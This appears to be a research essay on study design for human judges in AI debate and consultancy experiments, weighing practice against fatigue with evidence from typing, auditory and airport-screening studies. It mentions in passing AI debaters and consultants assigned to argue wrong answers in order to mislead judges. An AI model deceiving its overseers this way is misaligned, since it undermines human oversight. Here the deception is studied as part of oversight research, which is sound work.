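| 16 November | 170 | 34 | New prompt that encourages conflict |
| 24 November | 336 | 42 | Debates only; debaters revise after criticism |
| 30 November | 578 | 58 | Short arguments against long ones |
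| 7 December | 318 | 86 | Equal word counts for debate and consultancy |
| 12 December | 241 | 101 | Interactive only; new consultant prompt |
| 20 December | 953 | 112 | Main test; best of 16 drafts |
| 10 January | 480 | 158 | No transcript at all |
| 12 January | 519 | 181 | Weaker debaters |

Every experiment also had its own questions, since a person cannot usefully answer the same question twice. So the questions, models and prompts change down the table as experience increases. In the experiments with GPT-4 models, which end with the main test, accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92%. Judges could still have learned something from 100 judgments without feedback, because harder questions or a more persuasive wrong debater in a later batch could easily have hidden the improvement. Accuracy estimates from the smaller batches are also imprecise. If half of the 152 judgments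 in the second experiment were debates, the standard error on their accuracy is nearly four percentage points.

The judges' experience is much less likely to have distorted the main comparison here than in the New York study. The same judges did debates and consultancies from one set of 47 questions over the same four weeks, and each judge did about equal numbers of the two. They scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. Both formats were familiar by then, since the judges had worked with them since November. Debate also beat consultancy in every earlier experiment that included both. Because this advantage appeared in the first week and again after more than 100 judgments, it is hard to attribute to the judges' stage of practice. The models also changed, however, so changes in the size of the gap over time don't show a learning curve.

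Two other comparisons in the study do involve sessions held at different times. One is with the no-transcript baseline, in which judges saw only the question and the two answers. It started three weeks after the main test, and judges scored 60% on it, 28 points below debate. By then they had seen well over a hundred pairs of answers and might have learned how the writers tend to phrase correct ones, which would raise the baseline score and make the benefit of debate look smaller. Or they might have been bored by a task with no transcript to read, which would lower the score. Boredom can't account for much of the gap, because even an attentive judge has little basis for choosing an answer without arguments. Michael and colleagues found that in 91% of debates, their judges' opening estimates, made before any argument, were between 45% and 55%.

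In the last experiment, which used weaker debaters, judges were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. Khan and colleagues conclude that less persuasive debaters help judges less. Practice should have raised accuracy, so it cannot explain this result, but weariness with the whole project could explain part of it. Running a few GPT-4-Turbo debates in the same batch would have ruled this out.

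A trend within the main test would depend on how each judge scheduled the questions. At nine minutes each, 47 questions take about seven hours. A judge could do two a day for most of the four weeks or finish in one long day, and these schedules give quite different values of *T* for the same *E*. Khan and colleagues randomised the position of the answers and which answer an expert had to defend, so that a judge's lean towards one position would not distort the result. Measuring a trend across the batch would also require the question order to vary between judges.

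### How much room there was to improve

A flat accuracy curve is less informative when judges have little room to improve. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5% on their questions, because some of the official answers are disputable. Judges in human debates already scored 84%.

Practice may have had even less room to improve accuracy in the later study. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a judge chose the wrong answer and recorded the causes, sometimes more than one per case. In two thirds of the wrong debate judgments, the debater with the correct answer had picked poor quotations. Judges' own mistakes, such as inattention, invalid logic, misleading intuition and accidental clicks, contributed to at most 36% of the wrong judgments. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, so if practice had removed all of their own mistakes and changed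 nothing else, accuracy would have risen by at most about four points.

Distinguishing 88% from 92% takes around 880 early judgments and 880 late ones, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. The main test had fewer than 1,000 judgments in total, about half of them debates. Improvement could exceed four points, since a very skilled judge might decide correctly even when the right side argues poorly. Still, consultancy would suit a study of practice better. Judges there were wrong 22% of the time, most commonly because they failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and people can presumably learn to ask the questions that would draw it out.

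### Choosing the judges

Khan and colleagues used a qualifying phase to cut their pool from 30 judges to 21. Selecting judges this way can create a false trend through regression to the mean. High scores on a short test reflect both skill and luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next test.

Suppose 32 equally skilled people each judge 20 pilot debates, and each person has an 80% chance of judging any debate correctly. By chance, some will score 90% and others 70%. If the researcher invites the higher-scoring half to the main study, those 16 will have averaged about 87% in the pilot and will average 80% afterwards. A chart of their results would show a seven-point drop at the start of the main study, which a reader might well mistake for fatigue.

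The opposite error is also possible. If the 32 people do differ in skill, comparing the pilot average of all 32 with the main-study average of the 16 who remained makes accuracy appear to rise, just as it does when weaker judges quit. Leaving the pilot scores out of the trend avoids both problems. Khan and colleagues also selected judges on their agreement with one another and the quality of their written explanations rather than on accuracy, which should weaken regression to the mean. Some regression is still possible because a lucky run can also raise a person's agreement with others.

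### One debate per judge

Newer studies have often used many judges who each do very little work. Carro and colleagues gave each judge one debate, and Recchia and colleagues gave each person four questions. This design is good for measuring a protocol's average effect and avoids most problems with fatigue, but it provides almost no evidence about learning.

Participants in the Recchia experiment always answered each question alone before they talked to the model. A second look at a question may help even without a model, so some of the rise from 55% to 71% could come from the extra time. In the earlier sandwiching data that Recchia and colleagues discuss, longer conversations were linked to wrong answers. Tiredness could explain this link, but so could the selective deferral that they suspect, or the difficulty of the questions, since a hard question would produce both a long conversation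 and a wrong answer.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks sway judges. They recruited people online, gave them a practice round with immediate feedback, and then had each person judge one debate about the culprit in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon or padding. Across 369 judges, these tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

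Liu and colleagues also asked participants about their experience with judging debates, taking part in debates, and detective puzzles. None of the three was associated with higher accuracy. Participants who knew detective puzzles well were right less often than those who didn't (42% vs. 58%), but a p-value of 0.048 is weak evidence given the number of comparisons.

The comparison does not show that judges fail to learn from experience, because it is between different people, whose *skill* in the basic equation differs before they have judged anything. Someone who gained 0.4 in log-odds from years of judging but started 0.4 below average will look no better than a novice. People who seek out debating may also be more confident, or more easily swayed by a good speech. Their experience was also of a different task. Judges at school tournaments reward the better performance and never find out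 who was right, because the question usually has no correct answer.

The same problem can make practice look helpful. In the New York study, the two most accurate judges of human debates made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them. They averaged 18 each, while the average participant judged about eight. The extra practice may have made them this accurate, but good judges may instead have enjoyed the work and done more of it, or the team may have given them more. Only comparing each judge's early debates with the same judge's later ones, on equally hard questions, would begin to separate these explanations.

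Even as a comparison between people, the null result from Liu and colleagues is not strong. Overall accuracy was about 52%, close to guessing, and experience can improve little on a task where hardly anyone can find the culprit. If half the judges had been experienced, a sample of this size would reliably detect only a difference of about 15 points or more.

With repetition, a judge in this study might learn to distrust the side that used a trick. The 88 people who could say afterwards which side had used one had agreed with that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the others. They were no more accurate, however. Liu and colleagues had given the tricks to the true side as often as to the false side, so distrusting the padded argument led people away from the culprit as often as towards him. A judge who learned this distrust over 40 debates would change her verdicts a good deal,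 but her accuracy would stay the same.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit opened the debate and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as a bias towards the first speaker, but they used only four stories. The true side opened in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, where judges who explained their decisions were right 72% and 66% of the time. It spoke second in the stories about a briefcase and a trophy, where those judges were right 29% and 51% of the time. Speaking order might explain the difference, or the first two stories might simply be easier. The study can't separate these explanations because each story had only one speaking order.

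Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed a comprehension check or read faster than 400 words a minute. Each person judged one debate, so this removed those who never tried. In a study where each person judges 40 debates, the same rule would remove judgments that a conscientious judge made after skimming because she was tired, so the remaining data would understate fatigue.

### Inattentive judges

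Both long-running studies recorded errors that could come from fatigue. Michael and colleagues attributed 38% of wrong debate judgments and 20% of wrong consultancy judgments to missed arguments, which they labelled "judge inattentiveness". Khan and colleagues used the same label for misreading a debate or overlooking key evidence, and found it in 25% and 11%, respectively. An obvious next step is to plot these errors against the judge's position in the sitting and in the study. If they become more common towards the end of a sitting and less common after a break, tiredness is the likely cause. If they become rarer from month to month at the same point in a sitting, judges are learning where to look.

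Michael and colleagues have released their dataset. If it includes the time of each judge's turn, anyone could reconstruct each judge's sittings by treating a gap of, for example, several hours as a break. Adding the error labels to the same timeline would take a little more work but no new judges.

Both studies recorded few errors involving inattention, which makes a trend hard to detect. The percentages from the New York study are consistent with 24 wrong judgments in debates and 25 in consultancies, of which nine and five respectively involved inattention. Those 14 errors, spread over seven months and 19 people, are too few to show a trend of any realistic size. The main test by Khan and colleagues had 161 wrong judgments, of which about 25 involved inattention. If equal numbers of judgments fell in the first and second halves of sittings, those 25 errors would have to split at least 18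 to 7 before chance became an unlikely explanation, so fatigue would need to multiply the rate of inattention by about two and a half.

Both teams also looked for causes only where the judge was wrong. A judge who misses the decisive quotation and guesses will be right half the time, and those lapses go uncounted. The judge who overlooked the small arms later recovered, finishing with 99% confidence in the correct answer, and so appears in the data as a success. Coders who know a verdict was wrong may also be quicker to call the judge inattentive. A better count would come from people who read the transcripts and the judges' explanations without knowing the outcome or the date, and who also mark missed evidence in correct judgments, of which the main test has 792.

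The number of rounds per session is another measure that needs no coding, and it is available for all 413 sessions in the New York data. Judges there chose when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges often stopped too early because judging another round took time and effort. If so, a tired judge should stop sooner. A skilled judge may also stop sooner because she needs less evidence, and the feedback sessions advised judges to consider ending early when an AI debater was telling them nothing useful. Accuracy and confidence can partly distinguish the two causes, since stopping early through skill should not reduce accuracy, whereas a judge who stops because she is tired should be wrong more often, or at least less sure. Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds, partly to prevent judges from ending too early, so their data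 cannot be used this way.

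## Experiments that vary rest and then test everyone alike

None of the oversight studies described above varied how much rest judges had between debates. Psychologists have varied rest in other tasks for decades, most often in motor skills such as typing a sequence of keys. In their standard design, researchers randomly assign people to train with little rest (massed practice) or much rest (spaced practice) and give both groups the same amount of work. Everyone then rests for the same length of time and takes an equated test, in which all groups work on the same schedule.

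If the rest is long enough, fatigue has faded in every group by the time of the test. A gap between the groups that appears in training and disappears at the test was therefore due to fatigue, while a gap that remains shows that one group learned more. The table applies this reasoning to two imaginary groups of judges who each decide 40 debates, one group in a single sitting and the other in four sittings of ten with a full rest after each. The first row uses the basic equation with *b* = 0.02 and *g* = −0.02. The second adds the earlier assumption that tired judges learn less from each debate.

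| Assumption | 40th debate: one sitting | 40th debate: four sittings | Rested test: one sitting | Rested test: four sittings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue only hides learning | 70% | 81% | 84% | 84% |
| Fatigue also slows learning | 62% | 80% | 78% | 83% |

In the second row, the groups are 18 points apart at the end of training and five points apart at the test, so most of the training gap came from fatigue and the rest from a difference in learning. Unlike a regression, this comparison does not require an assumption about how quickly fatigue builds up.

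### Typing experiments with an equated test

Gupta and Rickard's 2026 finger-tapping study consisted of two experiments of this kind. In the first, 163 students typed the sequence 4-1-3-2-4 with their left hand as quickly and accurately as they could, until they had done so correctly 175 times. The spaced group did 35 trials of five sequences with 30-second breaks, and the massed group did seven trials of 25 sequences with 10-second breaks. Both groups then did 15 minutes of two-digit addition, which rested their fingers, and took a ten-trial test on the spaced schedule.

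In the second experiment, 186 students typed a nine-key sequence. Each group typed it correctly 108 times, either in trials of four with 30-second breaks or in trials of 12 with 10-second breaks. The rest and the test followed the same pattern as before.

In the table, *d* is the difference between the groups' average typing times divided by the spread among individuals. A positive value means the spaced group was faster. Errors are wrong keypresses per correct sequence.

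| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the end of training (*d*) | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Gap on the rested test (*d*) | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Bayes factor for no gap on the test | 2.76 | 2.51 |
| Test errors, spaced group | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Test errors, massed group | 0.17 | 0.60 |

About three quarters of the gap disappeared during the rest period. Gupta and Rickard conclude that massed practice temporarily slowed people but did little or no harm to their learning.

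The evidence that the gap shrank is much stronger than the evidence that it vanished. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the first experiment, the test results were 2.76 times as likely under equal learning as under unequal learning. By the guidelines Gupta and Rickard followed, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence. At the end of training in the same experiment, the Bayes factor for a real gap was above 6,000.

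Even this weak support for no difference depends on which sizes of difference the analysis assumed were likely. Gupta and Rickard used a common default, which gives a 50% chance that the difference is larger than about 0.7 standard deviations in either direction. A true difference of 0.15 is much smaller than that, so the calculation tends to count it in favour of no difference. Judging by the group sizes, the 95% interval for the difference at test is roughly −0.17 to 0.45 in the first experiment and −0.14 to 0.44 in the second. Even when the two are pooled, spaced practice could have an advantage of about a third of a standard deviation, and Gupta and Rickard say they cannot rule out a small one.

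The spaced group also made more errors on the test in both experiments, with Bayes factors of about 8 for a real difference. Typing times came only from correct sequences, so the spaced group may have gained its slight lead in speed by typing less carefully. If so, the groups' true skill was even closer than the times suggest, or the massed group was ahead. But the errors in training do not fit this simple explanation, because they were about equal in the first experiment and the massed group made more in the second.

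The test schedule may also have affected the results. The spaced group took the test on the schedule it had trained on, while the massed group switched from long trials to short ones. The switch could have helped the massed group by giving it an easier routine, or hurt it by giving it an unfamiliar one. Testing half of each group on each schedule would have shown whether the schedule had an effect.

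### Groups tested on their own schedules

Two earlier experiments from the same laboratory show why all groups need to be tested under the same conditions. In the first, from 2022, Gupta and Rickard had 159 people type for six minutes in bursts of either 10 or 30 seconds, with breaks of either 10 or 30 seconds. After a five-minute rest, each of the four groups returned to the schedule it had trained on. The jump in speed from before the five-minute rest to after it ranged from *d* = 1.41 for the group with long bursts and short breaks to a negligible 0.11 for the group with short bursts and long breaks. The group with short bursts and short breaks had a jump of 1.22.

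The size of the jump indicates how tired people were when training ended, but not which group had learned most. Comparing the groups' speeds on the test wouldn't show that either, because people who had trained with long bursts and short breaks began to tire again as soon as the test started.

The experiment does offer a way to find out how long breaks need to be. Ten-second breaks were too short to clear the fatigue from ten seconds of typing, but thirty-second breaks were enough, since a further five minutes of rest brought almost no improvement. A pilot study could find a sufficient break for judges by lengthening the breaks between debates until a much longer rest no longer produces a jump in accuracy.

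In 2024 Gupta and Rickard tried to work out when learning happens by fitting competing models to a similar experiment, with four groups of 41 to 43 people. The model in which all learning happens during work has the form

typing time = *a* + *B*·e^(−*rN*)·*N*^(−*k*) + *y*·*i* + *z*·*m*

*N* is the number of sequences typed since the experiment began, *i* the number since the current trial began, and *m* the number of trials completed since the last long rest. The terms with *N* describe skill, which improves quickly at first and then levels off towards a best possible time, *a*. The last two terms describe reactive inhibition, with *y* for slowing within a trial and *z* for inhibition left over from earlier trials. In the model of learning during breaks, the number of breaks replaces *N*. A hybrid model divides the learning between work and breaks.

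Gupta and Rickard compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The model of learning during breaks averaged 1,487 without reactive inhibition and 1,399 with it. The model of learning during work averaged 1,398, and the best hybrid 1,389. Allowing for fatigue improved the score by 88 points, while assuming that all learning happened during work rather than breaks improved it by one. The results are clear evidence that people tired, but very little evidence about when they learned.

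The groups in this experiment were not tested alike either, since each again kept its own schedule. People were also slower on the first test trial than the models predicted, probably because they needed longer to warm up after five minutes away than after a short break. In a short test, warm-up can make everyone look less skilled than they are.

### Learning during short breaks

Micro-consolidation is the theory that people learn a motor skill mainly or entirely during short breaks. Its supporters propose that the brain replays the practised sequence within seconds of stopping. Part of the evidence comes from brain recordings. Das and colleagues, who reject the theory, describe a study by Buch and colleagues in which apparent replay during rest correlated with the gains in speed that followed.

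Bönstrup and colleagues looked for a different sign of consolidation. If a memory becomes more stable during a break, a competing task should disrupt it more at the start of the break than later. They had 118 people type a second sequence immediately after each practice period and 126 people type it after a ten-second rest. As expected, the fitted learning curve rose more slowly in the group that typed the second sequence immediately. But the effect was small (*d* = 0.15, *p* = 0.04), and the two groups did not differ in their gains across the rests or in their total improvement over the first five trials. Training ended after twelve trials, and the groups were not tested after a rest to see whether one had learned more.

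If breaks add learning, people who take them should do better when everyone is tested under the same conditions. Das and colleagues checked this with 85 people in a laboratory and 358 online. One group typed in three 10-second bursts with 10-second rests, and the other typed for 30 seconds without stopping. The group with breaks improved more during training. Both groups then saw a three-second countdown and typed for 20 seconds, and the difference between them was no longer significant. It was also not significant after a five-minute rest or after a second round of training.

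This comparison is more direct than the one in Gupta and Rickard's 2026 experiments, where the massed group also had some breaks. Those experiments are still hard to explain by micro-consolidation. In the first, the spaced group had 1,020 seconds of break during training and the massed group had 70. If all learning happened in the breaks, each second of the massed group's breaks must have produced far more learning than each second of the spaced group's. That would be possible if a break consolidated whatever work had come just before it, however long the break was. An equated test cannot exclude this version of the theory, for the algebraic reason given earlier.

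Papers still disagree about whether gains over short breaks are more than recovery from fatigue. *Sequence action representations contextualize during early skill learning* maintains that they are, citing the experiment in which Bönstrup and colleagues halved the practice periods. *Expert Motor Synergies Emerge Predominantly Offline During Early Skill Learning* measures learning during a break as the difference between typing speed in the last second before it and the first second after it. Slowing at the end of a practice period would inflate that figure. *Interleaved premotor rTMS does not affect motor sequence learning* reports that magnetic stimulation of the brain during short rests had no effect on the gains, and treats both consolidation and recovery from fatigue as still possible explanations.

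A study can measure practice gains without settling this dispute, but the answer would matter to anyone deciding how many breaks to schedule. If breaks help judges learn, adding them would improve their skill as well as their comfort.

### Whether massed practice harms learning

Older studies of motor skills found a greater benefit from spaced practice. Lee and Genovese's 1988 meta-analysis, *Distribution of Practice in Motor Skill Acquisition*, found that massed practice harms both performance and learning. According to Donovan and Radosevich's 1999 paper, *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect*, the spaced groups in that review were ahead by 0.96 standard deviations at the end of practice and by 0.53 on later tests. By the logic of the two-phase design, fatigue accounted for a little under half of the advantage at the end of practice, and learning accounted for the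 rest.

Newell, Antoniou and Carlton objected in *Massed and distributed practice effects* (1988) that the review had defined practice and later tests too loosely to support a conclusion about learning, as Donovan and Radosevich report. Christina (1988) added that the effect of spacing depends on how long people rest before the test and how much they had practised before it, and that changing the test task can even reverse a result. Testing everyone alike therefore supports a conclusion about only one amount of practice, one length of rest and one kind of test.

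Donovan and Radosevich went on to combine 112 results from 63 studies, including studies of mental tasks. Spaced practice had an average advantage of 0.46, but the figure varied widely with the task:

- 0.97 for simple physical tasks
- 0.42 for mental tasks of average complexity
- 0.11 for complex physical tasks
- 0.07 for complex tasks that made both physical and mental demands

Judging a debate is closest to the tasks in the second group, but it is probably more complex than most of them, and more complex tasks tended to benefit less from spacing.

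These averages also mix learning with fatigue. Only 16 of the 112 results came from a test at least a day after practice. The others measured performance as soon as practice ended, when people in the massed groups were most tired. The advantage was no smaller in the 16 later results (0.51, against 0.45 in the immediate ones), which suggests that some of it was learning. But the later and immediate results came from different studies and tasks, so the comparison is rough. The least rigorous studies also reported an average effect about three times as large as the others (1.22 against 0.40).

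There is less evidence that spacing helps with thinking skills. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) describe a review by Moss in which spacing helped in more than 80% of studies of verbal information and of motor skills. Among studies of intellectual skills such as calculation, only a third found a benefit and half found no effect. However, Gupta and Rickard cite experiments in which spacing improved some cognitive skills, and they were surprised to find no benefit in typing.

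A judge has to remember dishonest debaters' tricks, which resembles learning verbal information, and follow arguments she has never seen before, which is closer to an intellectual skill. It is reasonable to expect some benefit from spacing, but the typing experiments and the older reviews give little idea of how much.

### An equated test for judges

The whole training phase in Gupta and Rickard's 2026 experiments contained about seven minutes of typing, less than the average judgment took in the study by Khan and colleagues. Researchers can still use the two-phase design with judges, because it does not depend on how quickly fatigue builds up and fades.

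Suppose judges decide twelve debates in an afternoon. One group works straight through, and the other takes a ten-minute break after every three debates. Everyone returns the next morning to judge four more. With *b* = 0.02 and *g* = −0.02 as before, and assuming each break clears all fatigue, the group without breaks would be 70% accurate on the twelfth debate and the group with breaks would be 74% accurate. Both would start the next day at 75%. A four-point gap is small, and a later section calculates how many judges are needed to measure such differences.

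The test should use new questions about stories that did not come up in training, because a judge who sees a debate again may remember the answer. A typist, by contrast, can be tested on the practised sequence. If every group judges the same test debates in the same order, differences in difficulty can't favour one group.

Both groups also need the same rest, in kind as well as in length. Gupta and Rickard's typists spent theirs doing arithmetic, which would be a poor rest for someone who had been weighing arguments. Two studies of movement suggest that what people do in a long rest can affect what they have learned by the end of it:

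- Albouy, Fogel and colleagues (2013), in *Daytime Sleep Enhances Consolidation of the Spatial but Not Motoric Representation*, let some people nap for up to 90 minutes while others lay awake. The nap improved people's grasp of the spatial pattern of a key sequence but not of the finger movements. Albouy and colleagues waited 45 minutes after the nap before testing anyone, so that grogginess would not distort the results.
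- Blischke and Malangré (2017), in *Task Complexity Modulates Sleep-Related Offline Learning in Sequential Motor Skills*, found that people became faster at a long, irregular series of arm movements after a night's sleep but not after a day awake. Sleep brought no such gain when the series was short or regular.

Quiet rest while awake may also affect memory, although *Post-Learning Offline Pauses Support Consolidation Beyond the Mind-Wandering State* notes that some studies find strong benefits and others find none. If the judges who worked straight through went home and slept while the others stayed up late, a gap on the test might reflect the difference in sleep rather than the schedule. Sleep is harder to control when the rest lasts overnight, but an hour's rest might leave some fatigue behind. Researchers can check for this by testing half of each group after a short rest and half after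 a longer one. If the judges who worked straight through catch up only after the longer rest, the shorter one was not enough to clear their fatigue.

Judges should get no feedback during the test, because they would keep learning from it, and a group that was behind might catch up before the researcher measured the gap. Feedback during training doesn't distort the comparison if both groups get the same amount. The test should also be short, so that judges don't get tired again, and it could open with an unscored practice debate to let them warm up.

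Measuring accuracy alone would not be enough, because judges who had breaks in training might read the test debates faster and make more mistakes. Typing speed alone was not enough in the 2026 experiments for the same reason. The researcher should record the time spent on each debate as well as the verdict, and should use the same AI model, prompts and number of rounds for everyone. In a consultancy study, splitting the results by whether the consultant was right would help to separate a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion.

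Dropouts could bias the comparison despite random assignment. Judges who find twelve debates in a row exhausting are more likely to quit than judges who get breaks, so those who remain in the massed group will be unusually resilient or keen. Inviting everyone back for the test, including those who stopped early, limits this bias. The groups will then differ somewhat in how many debates they judged, which the researcher should report.

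Even a perfect test, given to everyone under the same conditions, shows only whether people learned more on one schedule than on another. If both groups score 75%, they may have improved by five points or not at all. To measure the gain from practice, the study needs a third group that does not practise. Its members should be randomly assigned from the same pool, receive the same instructions, and take the same test at the same time of day. If they score 70%, practice raised the other groups' scores by five points.

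Some of those five points might come from getting used to the software and the format of the debates. Gupta and Rickard acknowledge a similar gap in their design. They had no group that typed random sequences, so they could not separate learning the sequence from getting better at pressing keys in general. For judges, a fourth group could spend the afternoon using the same software to read debates and answer simple questions about their content, without deciding who was right. Any advantage the practised judges had over this group would be much easier to attribute to practice in judging.

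A test before training is a cheaper alternative to the group that does not practise, and Das and colleagues began their experiments with one. However, a judge can't take the same test twice, so the researcher would need two equally difficult sets of debates, with half the judges starting on each. The early test also gives judges practice, and its four debates would be a substantial part of each judge's experience when only twelve more follow.

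## Session caps and work spread over several days

A session cap limits the minutes or items in one sitting. A team that worries about tired judges will usually apply one cap, say twelve debates, to everyone. This limits fatigue, but it also means the team can't measure how judges would perform after more than twelve debates in a row. Within the twelve, practice and fatigue still combine into a single trend.

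If the researcher instead draws each judge's cap at random from several lengths, the caps still limit fatigue, and the researcher can measure it by comparing the groups. Suppose each judge decides 48 debates, with one sitting a day. One group does two sittings of 24, another does four of 12, and a third does eight of six. The table shows expected accuracy on two stretches of the work. The fatigue account again uses *b* = 0.02 and *g* = −0.02, with full recovery overnight. In the break account, the log-odds again rise by 0.2 at each break and stay constant in between.

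| Schedule | Debates 19–24: fatigue account | Debates 19–24: break account | Debates 25–30: fatigue account | Debates 25–30: break account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sittings of 24 | 70% | 70% | 79% | 74% |
| 4 sittings of 12 | 75% | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| 8 sittings of 6 | 77% | 81% | 79% | 84% |

On debates 19 to 24, all the judges have the same cumulative experience, but some are finishing a sitting of 24 while others have just started a new sitting. At the 25th debate, everyone has just had a night's rest, so time on task is equal too. The groups now differ only in how many breaks they have had (one, two or four). If they score alike, the breaks had no effect of their own, and the gap on debates 19 to 24 came from fatigue or from learning that shows only after a rest. If the gap persists, either the breaks themselves helped or judges learned less per debate in the long sittings.

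Groups capped at six and 12 debates per session both start a new session at the 25th debate, because six and 12 both divide 24. With caps of 10 and 24, the groups would not start a new session together until after 120 debates, so it is better to choose caps where the smaller divides the larger.

Judges capped at 24 debates can stop after ten. Because tired judges will probably leave first, the researcher should compare judges by the cap they were given, not by how long they worked.

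### Airport screeners with a longer limit

European rules let airport security screeners inspect X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a time, after which they must take a ten-minute break or change tasks. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned screeners at an international airport to sessions of either 20 minutes or up to 60 minutes. Screeners in the 60-minute group could stop early if they felt tired. The airport's software added a fictional threat to about one image in 45. Over four months, the 22 screeners with the longer limit caught 85.5% of these threats, and the 19 with the 20-minute limit caught 85.7%.

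This is weaker support for hour-long sessions than it first appears. Sessions under the 60-minute limit lasted only 34.7 minutes on average, against 20.8 in the other group. If every session had been of average length, a typical image would have come only seven minutes later in the longer sessions than in the shorter ones. Based on the spread between screeners, the 95% interval for the difference in detection runs from about 4.6 points worse to 4.2 points better. The analysis also left out screeners who had completed fewer than eight sessions, which could unbalance the groups if the longer limit affected who kept coming to that post.

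Within the longer sessions, detection held steady at low and average workloads but fell over time when screeners had many images to inspect per minute, which was the case for only about 15% of images. At every workload, screeners became slightly faster and sent slightly fewer bags to be searched as the session went on. Buser and colleagues had no record of which rejected bags were harmless, so they could not tell whether sensitivity had fallen or the criterion had shifted. A debate study can avoid this problem because the researchers know the right answer to every question.

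The airport study followed a laboratory experiment by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, in which screeners inspected simulated baggage for 60 minutes. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Performance did not decline in either group, and the breaks did not affect it. Buser (2023) adds in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that the 71 screeners took the test twice, once with threats in half the images and once with threats in one in eight. Their sensitivity rose a little after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because they had warmed up or got used to the test.

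The screeners' criterion also shifted. They raised more false alarms in the second 20 minutes than in the first when threats were common, and fewer when threats were rare. They had known from the start how common threats would be, but adjusted only after some time at the task. Judges may adjust similarly to how often an AI system is wrong. If they do, a new cap that coincides with a new mix of right and wrong answers would appear to change their vigilance.

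A third experiment, which the airport paper attributes to Chavaillaz and colleagues, gave novices an hour of simulated screening with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked, and found no difference in performance. These experiments suggest that people can search images for half an hour or more with little loss of performance. They are weaker evidence about judges, who may need nine minutes for a single debate and must keep its arguments in mind throughout.

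### Breaks that change who stays

Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, tested short diversions on 270 online workers doing at least an hour's worth of small tasks. Some workers saw a comic, some could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds, and some had no breaks. Each condition had 30 workers for each of three tasks. The researchers adjusted pay so that breaks did not change what people earned, and included items with known answers to measure accuracy.

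The effect of breaks on how much work people did depended on the task. Among people rating Wikipedia articles, the regression results imply that those who saw comics did about 4.6 times as much work before leaving as those without breaks, and those who could gamble did about three times as much. On the quick task of identifying the subjects of images, the gamble more than halved the amount of work people did. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suggest that the gamble was merely a distraction on that task. Breaks produced no significant change in accuracy or speed on any task.

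The breaks affected how long people stayed, so dropout makes late accuracy hard to compare here too. Breaks that keep weaker workers from leaving will lower average accuracy on late items even if nobody's work gets worse. The first few items allow a fairer comparison because nearly everyone completes them, but they come too early to show much fatigue. A study of judges can avoid this problem by hiring people for a fixed number of debates and paying a bonus for finishing them all, on the same terms in every group.

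### Where existing limits come from

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, cite British guidance that calls for breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening, and report an interval of 20 to 30 minutes for airport baggage screening. They trace such rules to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They detected fewer of the jumps after half an hour, and he recommended a limit of 30 minutes for work that needs constant vigilance.

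Psychologists have since run many laboratory experiments with similar tasks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four looked at real work. Two concerned radar, one concerned breast screening, and the fourth was the airport study. One of the radar studies, a short wartime report, found a decline, and the other, with 16 operators, found none. Linking any particular limit to the laboratory research also involves some guesswork. Buser writes that the European 20-minute rule probably comes from vigilance experiments, and her source is a conversation with an airport security expert.

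Mackworth's observers had to catch a brief, simple event that they would miss if they looked away, whereas a debate judge can reread the transcript at her own pace before she decides. With debates that take nine minutes each, a 20-minute limit would mean a break after every second one, and the clock experiments give no reason to think she would need it. Those experiments are a better guide for someone who watches a stream of AI output for rare errors as it scrolls past.

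### The same practice over two, four or eight days

In *Less Is More* (2012), Molloy, Moore and colleagues divided practice in nearly the same way as the 48-debate example. Their 48 listeners heard three tones at a time and picked the one that was higher than the other two. The software reduced the difference as they succeeded, until it found the smallest difference they could hear about 79% of the time. People in three of the groups did 1,600 trials each, at 800 a day for two days, 400 a day for four days or 200 a day for eight days. Those in a fourth group did only 800 trials each, at 100 a day for eight days. Everybody took the same short test the day after their last session, and 31 people returned for another test four to six weeks later.

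All four groups improved by about the same amount at the first test, and they kept the improvement over the following weeks. With only about a dozen people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers matched the groups on their first scores instead of assigning people at random, and even the longest sessions included a five-minute break after every 200 trials.

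The group that did half the work makes cumulative experience harder to measure. If people learn as much from 100 trials a day as from 200, they learned twice as much per trial in the short sessions, and no single value of *b* fits both groups. The effect of breaks also changed during training. People gained most overnight at the beginning, gained less as training went on, and in some cases eventually started a session worse than they had finished the one before. A regression with one coefficient for all breaks would average early gains with late losses.

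Molloy and colleagues then compared one day of 800 trials with four days of 800 trials each. The two groups did not differ significantly on the fifth day or a month later. The one-day group kept improving after practice ended, but the four-day group did not. The four-day group's performance worsened towards the end of each session, perhaps because these sessions had longer blocks and fewer breaks than before. The researchers suspect fatigue, since performance would have levelled off if people had merely stopped learning, but they could not rule out that hearing the same tones so often had dulled people's perception of them.

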